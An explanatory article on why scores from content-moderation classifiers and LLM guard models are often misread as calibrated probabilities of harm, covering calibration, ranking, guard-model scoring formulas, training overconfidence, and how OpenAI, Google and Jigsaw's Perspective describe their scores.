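# Classifier confidence scores mistaken for calibrated harm probabilities

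## What a moderation score is and when it counts as a probability

A moderation score is a number between 0 and 1 that software assigns to a text. A higher score means the text looks more like something a safety policy forbids. Chat services, social networks and firms that build products on large language models use these scores to decide which texts to block. The software may be a moderation service that a company such as OpenAI runs for outside developers, or it may be a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a prompt (what the user types) or a response (what the chatbot writes back) breaks a safety policy. Guard models are now usually language models with further training for this task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the guard model checks both prompts and responses,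 and the service rejects or withholds any that the guard model finds in violation.

A score has no effect until someone ties an action to it. AWS's *Score definitions*, a help page for Amazon's cloud customers, says that the score "by itself doesn't block any content". The operator has to set a threshold, the value at or above which the system acts. For example, a chat service might block any prompt scored 0.9 or above. If it receives three prompts scored 0.97, 0.88 and 0.02, it blocks the first and answers the other two, treating them the same. The operator then tells a colleague that the blocked prompts are "90% likely to be harmful".

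The operator could have got the idea that a score is a probability from published documentation. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for beginners in machine learning, treats a spam filter's output of 0.99 as a 99% chance that the email is spam. The documentation for *HarmAug-Guard*, a small guard model, calls its score "unsafe probability" and sets the default threshold at 0.5. *Guard Results API Endpoint*, from the security vendor Lakera, describes the confidence levels of Lakera's detectors as "indicating the probability" that a text contains a given threat. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, by contrast, describes the scores as the model's "confidence" that a text contains a certain kind of content, and advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic blocking decision. Even so, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum, in the thread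 *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, whether to allow flagged images that score under 50%. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their tests because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

### Calibration

A score deserves to be read as a probability when it agrees with frequencies. Statisticians call this agreement calibration: of all texts scored 0.8, 80% belong to the class in question. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, write the condition as

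P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s, for every value of s

where f(X) is the score of the text X, and Y equals 1 if the text belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. In words, among the texts that receive the score s, the share that belongs to the class is s. To check this, the operator of the chat service could collect every prompt that scored 0.9, have trained raters apply the written policy to each one, and count. Nine violations in ten would mean a match at that value, and the operator would then have to repeat the exercise at 0.3, 0.6 and so on. If the scores passed everywhere, the blocked prompts as a group would be at least 90% violations, since the group also contains prompts that scored 0.95 or 0.99.

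Calibration can be checked only on groups of predictions. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the UK Met Office's explanation that one dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, since 80% is not certainty, but over many such days it should rain about 80% of the time. They also reproduce a table of rain forecasts from 1920 in which fifteen forecasts fell between 40% and 49%. It rained after eight of them (53%), so the forecaster was somewhat too low in that range, as far as fifteen cases can show. Likewise, a single blocked prompt cannot show that the operator is wrong, but a few hundred can.

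### Ranking

Unlike calibration, which concerns the scores' numerical values, ranking concerns only their order, meaning how well they place violating texts above harmless ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC ("area under the ROC curve"), which is the chance that a randomly drawn violating text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an AUC of 1.0 for perfect separation of the two classes and 0.5 for random output.

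A score can have either property without the other. Suppose the chat service's guard model is perfectly calibrated, and an engineer adds a line of code that squares every score, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the general rule that no strictly increasing transformation changes the AUC. (*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) extends the rule to every map that never decreases, which goes slightly too far, because a map with flat stretches can turn ordered pairs into ties.) After squaring, though, the scores are no longer calibrated, because prompts that now score 0.81 still break the policy nine times in ten, and those that score 0.25 break it half the time.

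Suppose a moderation service squared its classifier's scores. If the blocking threshold stayed at 0.9, the service would stop blocking prompts whose original score was between 0.9 and about 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.81 would make the service block exactly the same prompts as before, but an operator who read scores as probabilities would now describe a prompt at the threshold as 81% likely to be harmful instead of 90%. Sensible blocking at a threshold of 0.9 is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.9 is a probability.

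A score can also be calibrated without ranking texts by how likely they are to be harmful. The base rate is the share of texts in a given stream that truly belong to the harmful class. If it is 5% for the chat service, a program that ignores the text and returns 0.05 every time is perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the texts it scores 0.05 break the policy. But since every text gets the same score, using this program in place of the guard model would block no prompts at a threshold of 0.9 and all of them at a threshold of 0.05.

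Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) use this constant score in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* to argue that calibration alone does not make a model informative. They contrast it with a model that returns slightly less than 0.5 for every negative case and slightly more than 0.5 for every positive one. That model ranks every positive case above every negative one, but its scores are useless as probabilities because every case at 0.51 is positive and every case at 0.49 is negative. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a weather example in which rain falls on odd days and never on even days. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps a person decide whether to carry an umbrella.

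*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) scores content moderators separately on calibration and on how well their confidence ranks their mistakes. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), some real guard models rank well but are poorly calibrated.

### One thousand prompts

Operators usually judge a filter by counting its errors at the threshold they have chosen. Suppose raters go through 1,000 consecutive prompts to the chat service and mark each one by the written policy. With invented figures, the tally might look like this:

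| | Breaks the policy | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 or above (blocked) | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Scored below 0.9 (answered) | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

"Harmless" here means only that the prompt breaks no rule in the policy. The base rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of violating texts that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the system flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that violate the policy, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. Hu calls the share of violating texts that get through, here 20%, the "miss rate", and calls the false positive rate the "false-alarm rate". Recall, the false positive rate and precision are all calculated at one fixed threshold, as Google points out in its course, and they change when the operator moves it.

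Accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct, is 97.1% in this example. That figure is of little use to the operator, because a program that blocked nothing would be 95% accurate.

Precision is the figure to compare with the operator's sentence, and it falls well short. If the scores were calibrated for policy violations, at least 53 of the 59 blocked prompts should have been violations. Only 40 were, and chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large. The scores still rank prompts fairly well. Every violating prompt that was blocked scored higher than every harmless prompt that was answered. These pairs make up 78% of all pairs of a violating and a harmless prompt (40 × 931 out of 50 × 950), so the AUC is at least 0.78.

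A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing a piece of evidence. A posterior is the probability they give it after updating the prior on that evidence by Bayes' rule, which compares how often the evidence appears when the event happens with how often it appears when it doesn't. For example, a walker might give rain a 20% chance at breakfast (the prior) and a 70% chance after seeing dark clouds (the posterior).

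In the table, the probability that a prompt breaks the policy is 5%, and it rises to 68% once we know the service blocked the prompt. With the same guard model, the second probability would be lower if violations were rarer.

### What "90% likely to be harmful" claims

The operator's sentence is true only if the score matches a frequency, that frequency holds for this service's traffic, and the event being counted is harm. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

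Suppose the guard model's developer labels a large test set and finds that only 68% of the texts scored 0.9 or above are violations, and the operator finds the same 68% on the chat service. Suppose also that every violation does harm. The only error is then that the score doesn't match the frequency of violations, and the operator could correct the sentence by replacing "90%" with "68%".

Suppose the developer did the work well, and texts scored 0.9 in the test set broke the policy exactly nine times in ten. The scores may still not match the violation rate elsewhere. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines perfect calibration relative to a stated distribution, meaning a particular source of cases, so a score is never calibrated in general. Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only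 for changes in the class shares or in how much each kind of error matters. If the chat service is popular with crime novelists who ask about poisons and stab wounds, many of its harmless prompts will resemble violations, and the share of true violations among prompts scored 0.9 may be far below 90%. The match can also weaken over time. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

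Finally, suppose the operator checked the scores last week on the service's own prompts, and 90 of the 100 prompts that scored 0.9 were violations. The operator can then fairly say that a prompt scoring 0.9 is 90% likely to break the policy, but not that it is 90% likely to be harmful, because the raters were counting policy violations. A policy violation here means that a rater applying the written policy would mark the text as breaking it, and this is what a guard model learns to predict. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), every category describes what a text or image contains or expresses. The "illicit" category, for example, covers advice on committing illicit acts, whether or not anyone follows it. OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as a phrase that would fit.

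OpenAI's sample output shows the difference between a moderation score and a probability of harm. The input is a single frame from a war film, which scores about 0.86 for violence. The service flags it, though the chat service, with its threshold of 0.9, would let it through. The flag is correct because the category covers any depiction of death, violence or physical injury, but the frame presumably injured nobody. The opposite error is also possible. A user might ask how many painkillers are safe to take in a day, which breaks no rule and scores close to 0, then misread the answer and take too many. That injury is a harm event, a stated outcome in the world that either happens or does not, but a count of policy violations would not include it.

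## How a guard model turns a text into a score

The score that the chat service compares with 0.9 usually comes from a language model, the same kind of program that writes the chatbot's answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software then picks one. Most guard models need only one step, because their developers trained them to start every reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The score comes from the probabilities of those two words.

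### From the policy to the label words

A guard model receives the text to be judged together with the policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the input to Meta's guard model of the same name. The input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the required answer format. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the broken categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is labeled safe, and the reply is labeled unsafe with the code for criminal planning.

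Google's guard model has the narrower task of deciding whether the user's message breaks a single rule, such as the one against hate speech. The prompt printed in *ShieldGemma* (2024) contains that rule and requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No".

Before it has any probabilities, the model computes a logit for each token, an unbounded number that can be negative. To turn logits into probabilities, software raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Nearly all of those tokens are useless as a verdict, so the usual procedure keeps only the logits of the label words and renormalises, meaning that it rescales the two so that they add up to 1. With z for a logit, the formula that Liu and colleagues give comes to this for two labels:

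score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^z(unsafe) gives

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(z(unsafe) − z(safe)))

so the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose the logit of "unsafe" is 21 and that of "safe" is 17. The gap is 4, e^−4 is about 0.018, and the score is 1/1.018, or 0.982. Logits of 3 and −1 would give the same score. The gap can also be recovered from the score, because for a probability p it equals ln(p/(1−p)). The chat service's threshold of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

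The further the gap is from 0, the less a given change in it affects the score. Increasing the gap from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0.5 to 0.88, while increasing it from 6 to 8 raises the score only from 0.998 to 0.9997. A model that produces large gaps will therefore return scores close to 0 or 1, regardless of the texts.

### The probability that renormalising discards

The score can also be computed from probabilities instead of logits. Suppose that for some prompt the guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.55 and "safe" a probability of 0.05, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other tokens. Renormalising divides 0.55 by 0.60, which gives a score of 0.917, so the chat service blocks the prompt. This score is the probability that the model writes "unsafe" if it writes one of the two words. Another prompt, with probabilities of 0.11 and 0.01, would get the same score, although the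 model would write neither word 88% of the time.

Some of the discarded probability may belong to other spellings of the verdicts. If the 0.40 includes 0.25 for a capitalised "Safe" and 0.10 for a capitalised "Unsafe", then the two spellings of "unsafe" total 0.65 and those of "safe" total 0.30. The score drops to 0.684, and the prompt now passes. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) handle this for IBM's guard models by adding up the variants of "Yes" and "No" among the most probable tokens before computing a score.

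*ShieldGemma* has a more general formula, with two adjustable constants. Written with the probabilities of the two words, it is

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

This is plain renormalising when T = 1 and α = 0, the values the ShieldGemma team used for its published results. In the earlier example, with 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", setting T to 2 halves the logit gap and lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.768. Keeping T at 1 and setting α to 0.1 gives 0.813. The second prompt, with 0.11 and 0.01, would then score 0.656, because adding the same constant to both probabilities has more effect when both are small. A positive α therefore makes the score depend partly on the probability that renormalising discards. A developer who picks other constants gets a different score from the same model output.

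A properly trained guard model should put nearly all of its probability on its label words, since the responses it was trained on always begin with one. The probability on other words, which the score discards, is more likely to matter when a developer uses a general chat model as a guard. The ShieldGemma paper does this with GPT-4 for comparison, converting the log probability of the first token into a probability of violation.

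Even with a perfect set of label words, the gap always reflects the model's bias toward particular words as well as the text. Liu and colleagues fed several guard models a prompt that consisted of a single space. WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, from the chip maker Nvidia, gave it only 29.4%, a score of about 0.71 for an empty message. When the message was the single word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%.

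### One score for each category

A policy usually forbids several kinds of content, and an operator may want to treat them differently. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation model at the time. The model had eight output heads, small final layers on top of a shared network, with one head for each category. Five categories were broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three were severe forms of these, such as sexual content involving minors. Each head returned a separate number between 0 and 1, so the eight numbers did not have to add up to 1, and a text could score high in several categories at once.

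That model is no longer current, but its output format is still in use. According to OpenAI, its current moderation model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, plus one flag for the whole text. Guard models that answer with label words can also produce category scores, but they have to run once per category. Inan and colleagues do this by listing only the category of interest in the prompt.

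People often reduce several category scores to one by taking the highest. Inan and colleagues do this when they test moderation services that return a score per category, and they call the result a "probability score". The ShieldGemma team also takes the highest score from its own model. This makes sense as a rule for blocking, since the highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one category's score does. But it is a mistake to read the highest score as the chance that the text breaks at least one rule.

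Suppose a prompt about getting even with a neighbour scores 0.3 for violence, 0.3 for harassment and 0.3 for illicit advice. If each score is calibrated for its own category and the three violations are independent, the chance that the prompt breaks none of the rules is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance that it breaks at least one is 0.657. A service that compares the maximum score, 0.3, with a threshold of 0.5 would answer the prompt despite its roughly two-thirds chance of being a violation. The gap between the maximum score and the chance of any violation widens as the policy adds categories. With thirteen independent categories at 0.05 each, the chance of at least one violation is 49%.

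The chance of any violation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the three categories were nested, with every violation of a narrower one also violating the widest, that chance would be 0.3 and the maximum would be right. If no text could fall into more than one category, the chances would add up to 0.9. Real policies contain both nested categories and categories that rarely overlap. OpenAI defines "hate/threatening" as hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm, which places it inside "hate". In ShieldGemma's test data, raters marked only 141 of the roughly 1,800 violating items as breaking more than one policy. If the category scores are calibrated, the maximum is never too high, and it is too low whenever the categories are not nested.

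When the scores are noisy, a second error works in the opposite direction. The maximum tends to fall on the category with the largest overestimate, so a harmless text is more likely to get a spuriously high score as the number of categories grows. How far the two errors offset each other depends on the policy and the model. A guard such as Llama Guard doesn't need to combine category scores when it gives a single verdict on the whole policy, because the first word of its output covers every category in the prompt.

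### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their developers hope this improves decisions, and it gives operators an explanation. The verdict's probability is then conditional on both the text and the particular reasoning the model wrote. Suppose the guard first writes that the user wants to disable a neighbour's alarm to break in, and that this is criminal planning. Hardly any word but "unsafe" fits after that, so the model gives it a probability close to 1.

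To estimate the probability of an "unsafe" verdict given the text alone, a developer would have to run the guard many times, with fresh reasoning each time, and count the verdicts. If seven runs in ten ended in "unsafe", the estimate would be 0.7, even though each run might assign 0.999 to its own verdict.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a three-billion-parameter guard that judges text and images, and found that 99.8% of its verdict scores were at 0 or 1. When Na sampled the reasoning five times for each input and compared the verdicts in pairs, the verdicts differed in 2.5% of pairs for text and 7.8% for images. Averaging over many runs would therefore have produced few intermediate scores, at least for text. The length of the reasoning was almost uncorrelated with whether the verdict was right (a correlation of −0.03). Na suspects that the guard's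 verdict is largely determined before it writes anything, which would mean that the extreme scores are not just a by-product of conditioning on the reasoning.

Scores stuck at 0 and 1 leave the operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. When Na required the guard to flag at most 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there were few distinct scores between which to set a stricter threshold. This evidence comes from one reasoning guard, and Na was presenting a competitor, ResponseGuard, which writes no reasoning and returns a score in 68 milliseconds, compared with about ten seconds for the reasoning guard.

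A guard model can also write the score itself. The prompt in *FlexGuard* (2026) tells the model to name the categories a text violates and to give a numeric risk score according to a set of rules. This score is a rating against a rubric, so it isn't calculated from the probabilities of label words.

### Scoring the text under each label

All of the designs so far go from the text to a label. LLaDA-Guard, the guard model introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, goes the other way and compares how probable the text is if its label is "unsafe" with how probable it is if its label is "safe". Its score is

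s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

and a positive value of s means "unsafe".

The calculation uses a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, whereas most language models write from left to right. To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard places the label "unsafe" beside it, hides about 15% of the tokens and computes how probable the hidden tokens are, given the label and the tokens still visible. It does this for three random selections of tokens, scales each result to the full length of the prompt and averages them. It then repeats the procedure with the label "safe" and takes the difference between the two averages.

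*Safety Reconstructed* converts s to a number between 0 and 1 with the same function as before, 1/(1 + e^−s). If the tokens of a 100-token prompt average 0.04 higher in log probability under "unsafe" than under "safe", s is 4 and the score is 0.982. The same average difference over 250 tokens gives an s of 10 and a score of 0.99995, so a long text can reach an extreme score on weak evidence per token. The conversion also assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is true of few services' traffic.

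When LLaDA-Guard judges a response, it hides tokens only in the response and leaves the prompt visible, to keep the prompt from deciding the verdict on the response. Label-word guards have this weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a test with 250 harmless responses, each attached once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one. When the prompt was unsafe, the probability of "unsafe" for the response rose on average by 0.39 in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, 0.29 in WildGuard and 0.10 in LLaDA-Guard. It rose by less than 0.02 in ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses, so generative scoring is neither the only fix nor the best one.

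The best evidence for the generative design itself is a comparison in which the same model weights predict the label directly from the text, as is usual. Averaged over five test sets, the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of ranking, was 0.889 with direct prediction and 0.916 with generative scoring. The comparison probably favors generative scoring somewhat, because the weights had been trained to reconstruct text.

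### Why training pushes scores towards 0 and 1

Developers train a guard model on texts with yes-or-no labels, usually by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. The loss is −ln(score) for a text labelled "unsafe" and −ln(1 − score) for one labelled "safe", so it is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. The table gives these losses for several logit gaps. Its last column gives the average loss on ten texts that the model cannot tell apart, nine of them unsafe and one safe.

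| Logit gap | Score | Loss if label is "unsafe" | Loss if label is "safe" | Average loss, nine unsafe and one safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.000 | 0.800 |

In the last column, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.9, the true share of unsafe texts. A model that cannot tell the ten texts apart therefore gets the lowest loss by being calibrated, so cross-entropy does not by itself produce overconfidence.

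A large model can usually tell the one safe text from the nine unsafe ones. It can learn to use a detail found only in the safe text, such as a product name or an odd spelling. It can then give the unsafe texts a gap of 8 and the safe one a gap of −8, which lowers the average loss to 0.0003. Once every training text is on the correct side, doubling every gap changes no verdict or ranking but still lowers the loss, so training keeps enlarging the logits.

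The problem appears on new texts. The chat service receives ten more prompts of the same general kind. One is again harmless but lacks the telltale detail, so the model gives all ten a gap of 8 and a score of 0.9997, when 0.9 would have been right.

This account goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), who worked mostly with image classifiers. They observed that a network's accuracy on new images could keep improving while its cross-entropy on those images got worse, and attributed the difference to growing confidence. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) reported that language models' confidence kept rising during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one task, whether their predictions were right or wrong.

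How well the account fits guard models depends on how they were trained. ShieldGemma has up to 27 billion parameters and was trained on 10,500 examples for 4,000 steps of 16 examples each. That is about six passes through the data, not counting the altered copies added for fairness, which gives a model that size ample opportunity to pick up individual details. Llama Guard had about as many training texts but went through them only about once, which leaves much less room for memorising. Its high scores may owe more to the many texts that are easy to separate from the start, for which a larger gap lowers the training loss immediately.

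The labels add to the effect. The ShieldGemma team had three raters judge each text and kept the majority verdict, so a text that two raters called a violation got the same "Yes" as one that all three did. If two thirds of all possible raters would call a text a violation, a panel of three would reach that verdict only about 74% of the time. When it did, the training label would still be "Yes", and cross-entropy would push the score towards 1.

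As this account predicts, Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in several guard models. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, which was too high for their accuracy. But MD-Judge and Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which are also fine-tuned language models, were not overconfident in the same comparison. Fine-tuning on labels therefore does not always lead to overconfidence. Because Liu and colleagues tested finished models, their results cannot show which part of the training made the difference.

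*Safety Reconstructed* offers another explanation, that a model trained on a single verdict word can get by with shortcuts. Its experiment used XSTest, a set of test prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, and revealed each prompt to the guards a tenth at a time. Ordinary guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. LLaDA-Guard's scores changed more gradually. The two explanations are compatible, since shortcuts can explain which texts get a gap in the wrong direction, and growing logits can explain the size of the gap.

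LLaDA-Guard's training also applies cross-entropy to s, so a wider difference between the labels still lowers the loss. A second term in the loss rewards the model for predicting the words of the text well under the correct label. LLaDA-Guard was better calibrated than its competitors, but the comparison with a direct verdict measured only classification and ranking, so it doesn't show whether the second term, the scoring method or something else explains the better calibration.

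ResponseGuard compares its internal representation of a text with six learned reference points, two safe and four harmful, and its formula limits the logit gap to between −10 and 10. Na reports well-behaved scores, with many in the middle of the range. The limit alone is unlikely to be the reason, because a gap of 10 still allows a score of 0.99995, and Na did not test which part of the design was responsible.

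## Which event a provider's score refers to

To check a score against a frequency, a developer has to know which event to count. Developers who run Llama Guard or ShieldGemma write the policy into the prompt, so they decide what counts as a violation. With a hosted moderation service, the provider chooses the event, and developers can learn what it is only from the provider's documentation. OpenAI, Google and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which runs the widely used Perspective API, all describe their scores differently, and OpenAI and Jigsaw have changed their descriptions over the years.

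### OpenAI's changing description

OpenAI used to warn developers against reading scores the way the operator of the chat service did. Its old documentation, quoted by a forum user in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, defined a score as the model's confidence that a text violates OpenAI's policy for the category, and added, "The scores should not be interpreted as probabilities."

On 26 September 2024 OpenAI released a new moderation model and dropped that advice. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced "calibrated scores" that "more accurately represent the probability that a piece of content violates the relevant policies". This wording compares the new model with the old one but doesn't specify how closely the scores match the actual probabilities. In the version for developers, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a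 new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI gave the practical reason that a threshold set with one model should work "very similarly" with the next, because both would use the same scale. This advantage of calibration is limited because two calibrated models can disagree about a particular prompt. A threshold of 0.9 keeps its meaning after an upgrade but may block different prompts.

The move to the new scale did upset existing thresholds. In a reply to OpenAI's post, a user listed the scores that the old and new models gave the same input. Some of them were:

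| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.462 | 0.893 |
| Violence | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| Graphic violence | 0.464 | 0.176 |
| Self-harm | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |

A service that blocked harassment at 0.8 would have answered this prompt before the change and blocked it afterwards. One input isn't enough to tell which model's scores are closer to the true frequencies, but no single correction would have adapted the old thresholds to the new model, since some scores rose and another fell.

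OpenAI's sample output in the same post is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the scores. The message "I want to kill them!" with a picture of a crowd scores 0.30 for harassment and 0.63 for threatening harassment. Threatening harassment is a kind of harassment, just as threatening hate is a kind of hate, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. In the user's list, too, threatening harassment scored above harassment and threatening hate above hate. Each score could still be calibrated separately, because calibration is checked over all texts with the same score in a category, and the texts that score 0.63 for threatening harassment are a different group from those that score 0.30 for harassment. But an operator cannot consistently treat both numbers as probabilities for this one message.

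As of November 2026, OpenAI's moderation guide again uses the word "confidence", but the scores now refer to whether a text or image contains a certain kind of content. The old documentation and the 2024 announcement referred to violations of a policy, whereas a still from a war film contains violence whether or not any policy forbids it. The guide neither warns against reading the scores as probabilities nor promises that they are calibrated. Its warning about recalibration after upgrades is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 promise that thresholds would carry over.

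Calibration measurements would settle the matter, but OpenAI has published measurements only of ranking. In its information sheet of June 2026, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each of the thirteen categories. The lowest values are 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, and the highest is 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, and the sheet contains no calibration measure. OpenAI also did not say in its 2024 announcement which texts it had calibrated the scores on.

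OpenAI chooses the cut-offs for its yes-or-no flags separately from the scores and does not publish them. The developer who started the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* had an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35, while OpenAI's sample output shows harassment at 0.30 not flagged. A forum member replied that the cut-offs are not 0.5 and guessed that OpenAI tunes them by hand. If 0.35 were a calibrated probability, the flagged image would more likely than not be acceptable. Flagging it might still be sensible if missing a violent image is worse than stopping a harmless one.

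Developers who build on OpenAI's service sometimes repeat the strongest reading of its scores. *OpenAI moderation*, the documentation for a tool on Mozilla.ai's site that wraps the service, calls the highest category score a "probability" and describes each category score as "calibrated".

### Probability and severity at Google

In the Python library for its Gemini models, Google defines a type called HarmProbability with four levels (negligible, low, medium and high). Google describes it in three ways in the same file, as the probability that a piece of content "is harmful", the probability of its "being unsafe", and "the probability of the harm classification". These are different events, since a poison recipe in a crime novel might well be classified as "dangerous content" without ever harming a reader.

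Google's cloud platform shows developers the numbers behind the levels. Sample outputs in Google's *Safety and content filters* pair a probability score of 0.95 with the level "high", 0.72 with "medium" and 0.23 with "negligible". Google describes the four levels but doesn't give their boundaries. If 0.23 were the chance of harm, Google would be calling a nearly one-in-four chance negligible.

The platform also returns a severity score for how harmful the response might be. A text can score high on one and low on the other. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for developers who use the Gemini API directly, illustrates this with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. The probability score concerns whether a text belongs to a harm category, and the severity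 score concerns how bad it is if it does. Both come from judgements about the text. The severity scale has no unit, such as injuries, so multiplying the two scores does not give an expected amount of harm.

The score that determines whether a response is blocked depends on where the developer uses Gemini. The Gemini API and the settings page of the cloud console block by probability alone. By default, the cloud platform's own API blocks a response when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen level. If a response has a low probability and a high severity, and the developer has chosen to block only "high", the cloud API blocks it and the other two let it through, although the setting has the same name in all three places.

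Google turned the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, both in the Gemini API (as of October 2026) and on the cloud platform (as of June 2026), so these scores filter nothing unless the operator changes the settings. Some protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material, always stay on. In the Gemini API guide, Google attributes the default to the models' "inherent safety". On the cloud platform, "off" also means that Google returns no scores. The cloud page's instructions for raw web requests still list blocking at "medium" as the default, which contradicts the rest of the page. For developers who turn the filters on, Google promises not to change the cloud filter for a model version it has already released, a guarantee that users of other services lack.

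### Perspective and the share of readers

Of these providers' scores, the toxicity score from Jigsaw's Perspective refers to the most concrete event. At the launch in 2017, Google's *When computers learn to swear* described the scores as measuring how similar a comment was to comments that people had called "toxic". A later home page, Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defined the score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic". ModsysML's *Google*, a set of notes for developers who use Perspective, reproduces a fuller explanation. Three to ten crowd workers judged each training comment, and Jigsaw used the share who called it toxic as the label, so if 6 of 10 called it toxic, the label was 0.6. A score of 0.9 then means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic.

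Perspective's toxicity score refers to a reader's opinion of a comment. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but Perspective's training labels did not record whether anybody left. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the public definition requires both parts, while the instructions to raters accepted either one. They also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, the opposite of what a definition based on leaving would suggest.

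If a score is the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, it can be tested against data from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). Kumar, Kelley and colleagues paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", meaning at least three of the five raters chose that level or higher. If 90% of readers found a comment toxic, a panel of five would rate it toxic by this rule 99% of the time. Among comments that Perspective scored 0.9 or above, panels rated only about half toxic (the paper's figures range from 45% to 51%). Among comments scored between 0.6 and 0.7, they rated 24% toxic, compared with the roughly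 76% expected if the scores were shares of readers.

Part of this gap comes from how the question was asked. Jigsaw's raters answered yes or no, and some people who would call a comment "slightly toxic" on a scale would probably answer yes. Kumar and colleagues also chose more comments from the score ranges where raters had disagreed most in a pilot. That does not distort the comparison within a range, but their mixture of websites still differs from any one comment section. Some individual scores are harder to explain. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, and all five raters found it not toxic at all. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Hindi readers are unlikely to be so much less easily offended that this would explain the difference.

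Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the scores do not match how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how much raters agree. One reason they give is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a proportion not found in ordinary comment sections. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which the published documentation did not mention. The score for a longer comment therefore referred only to its opening.

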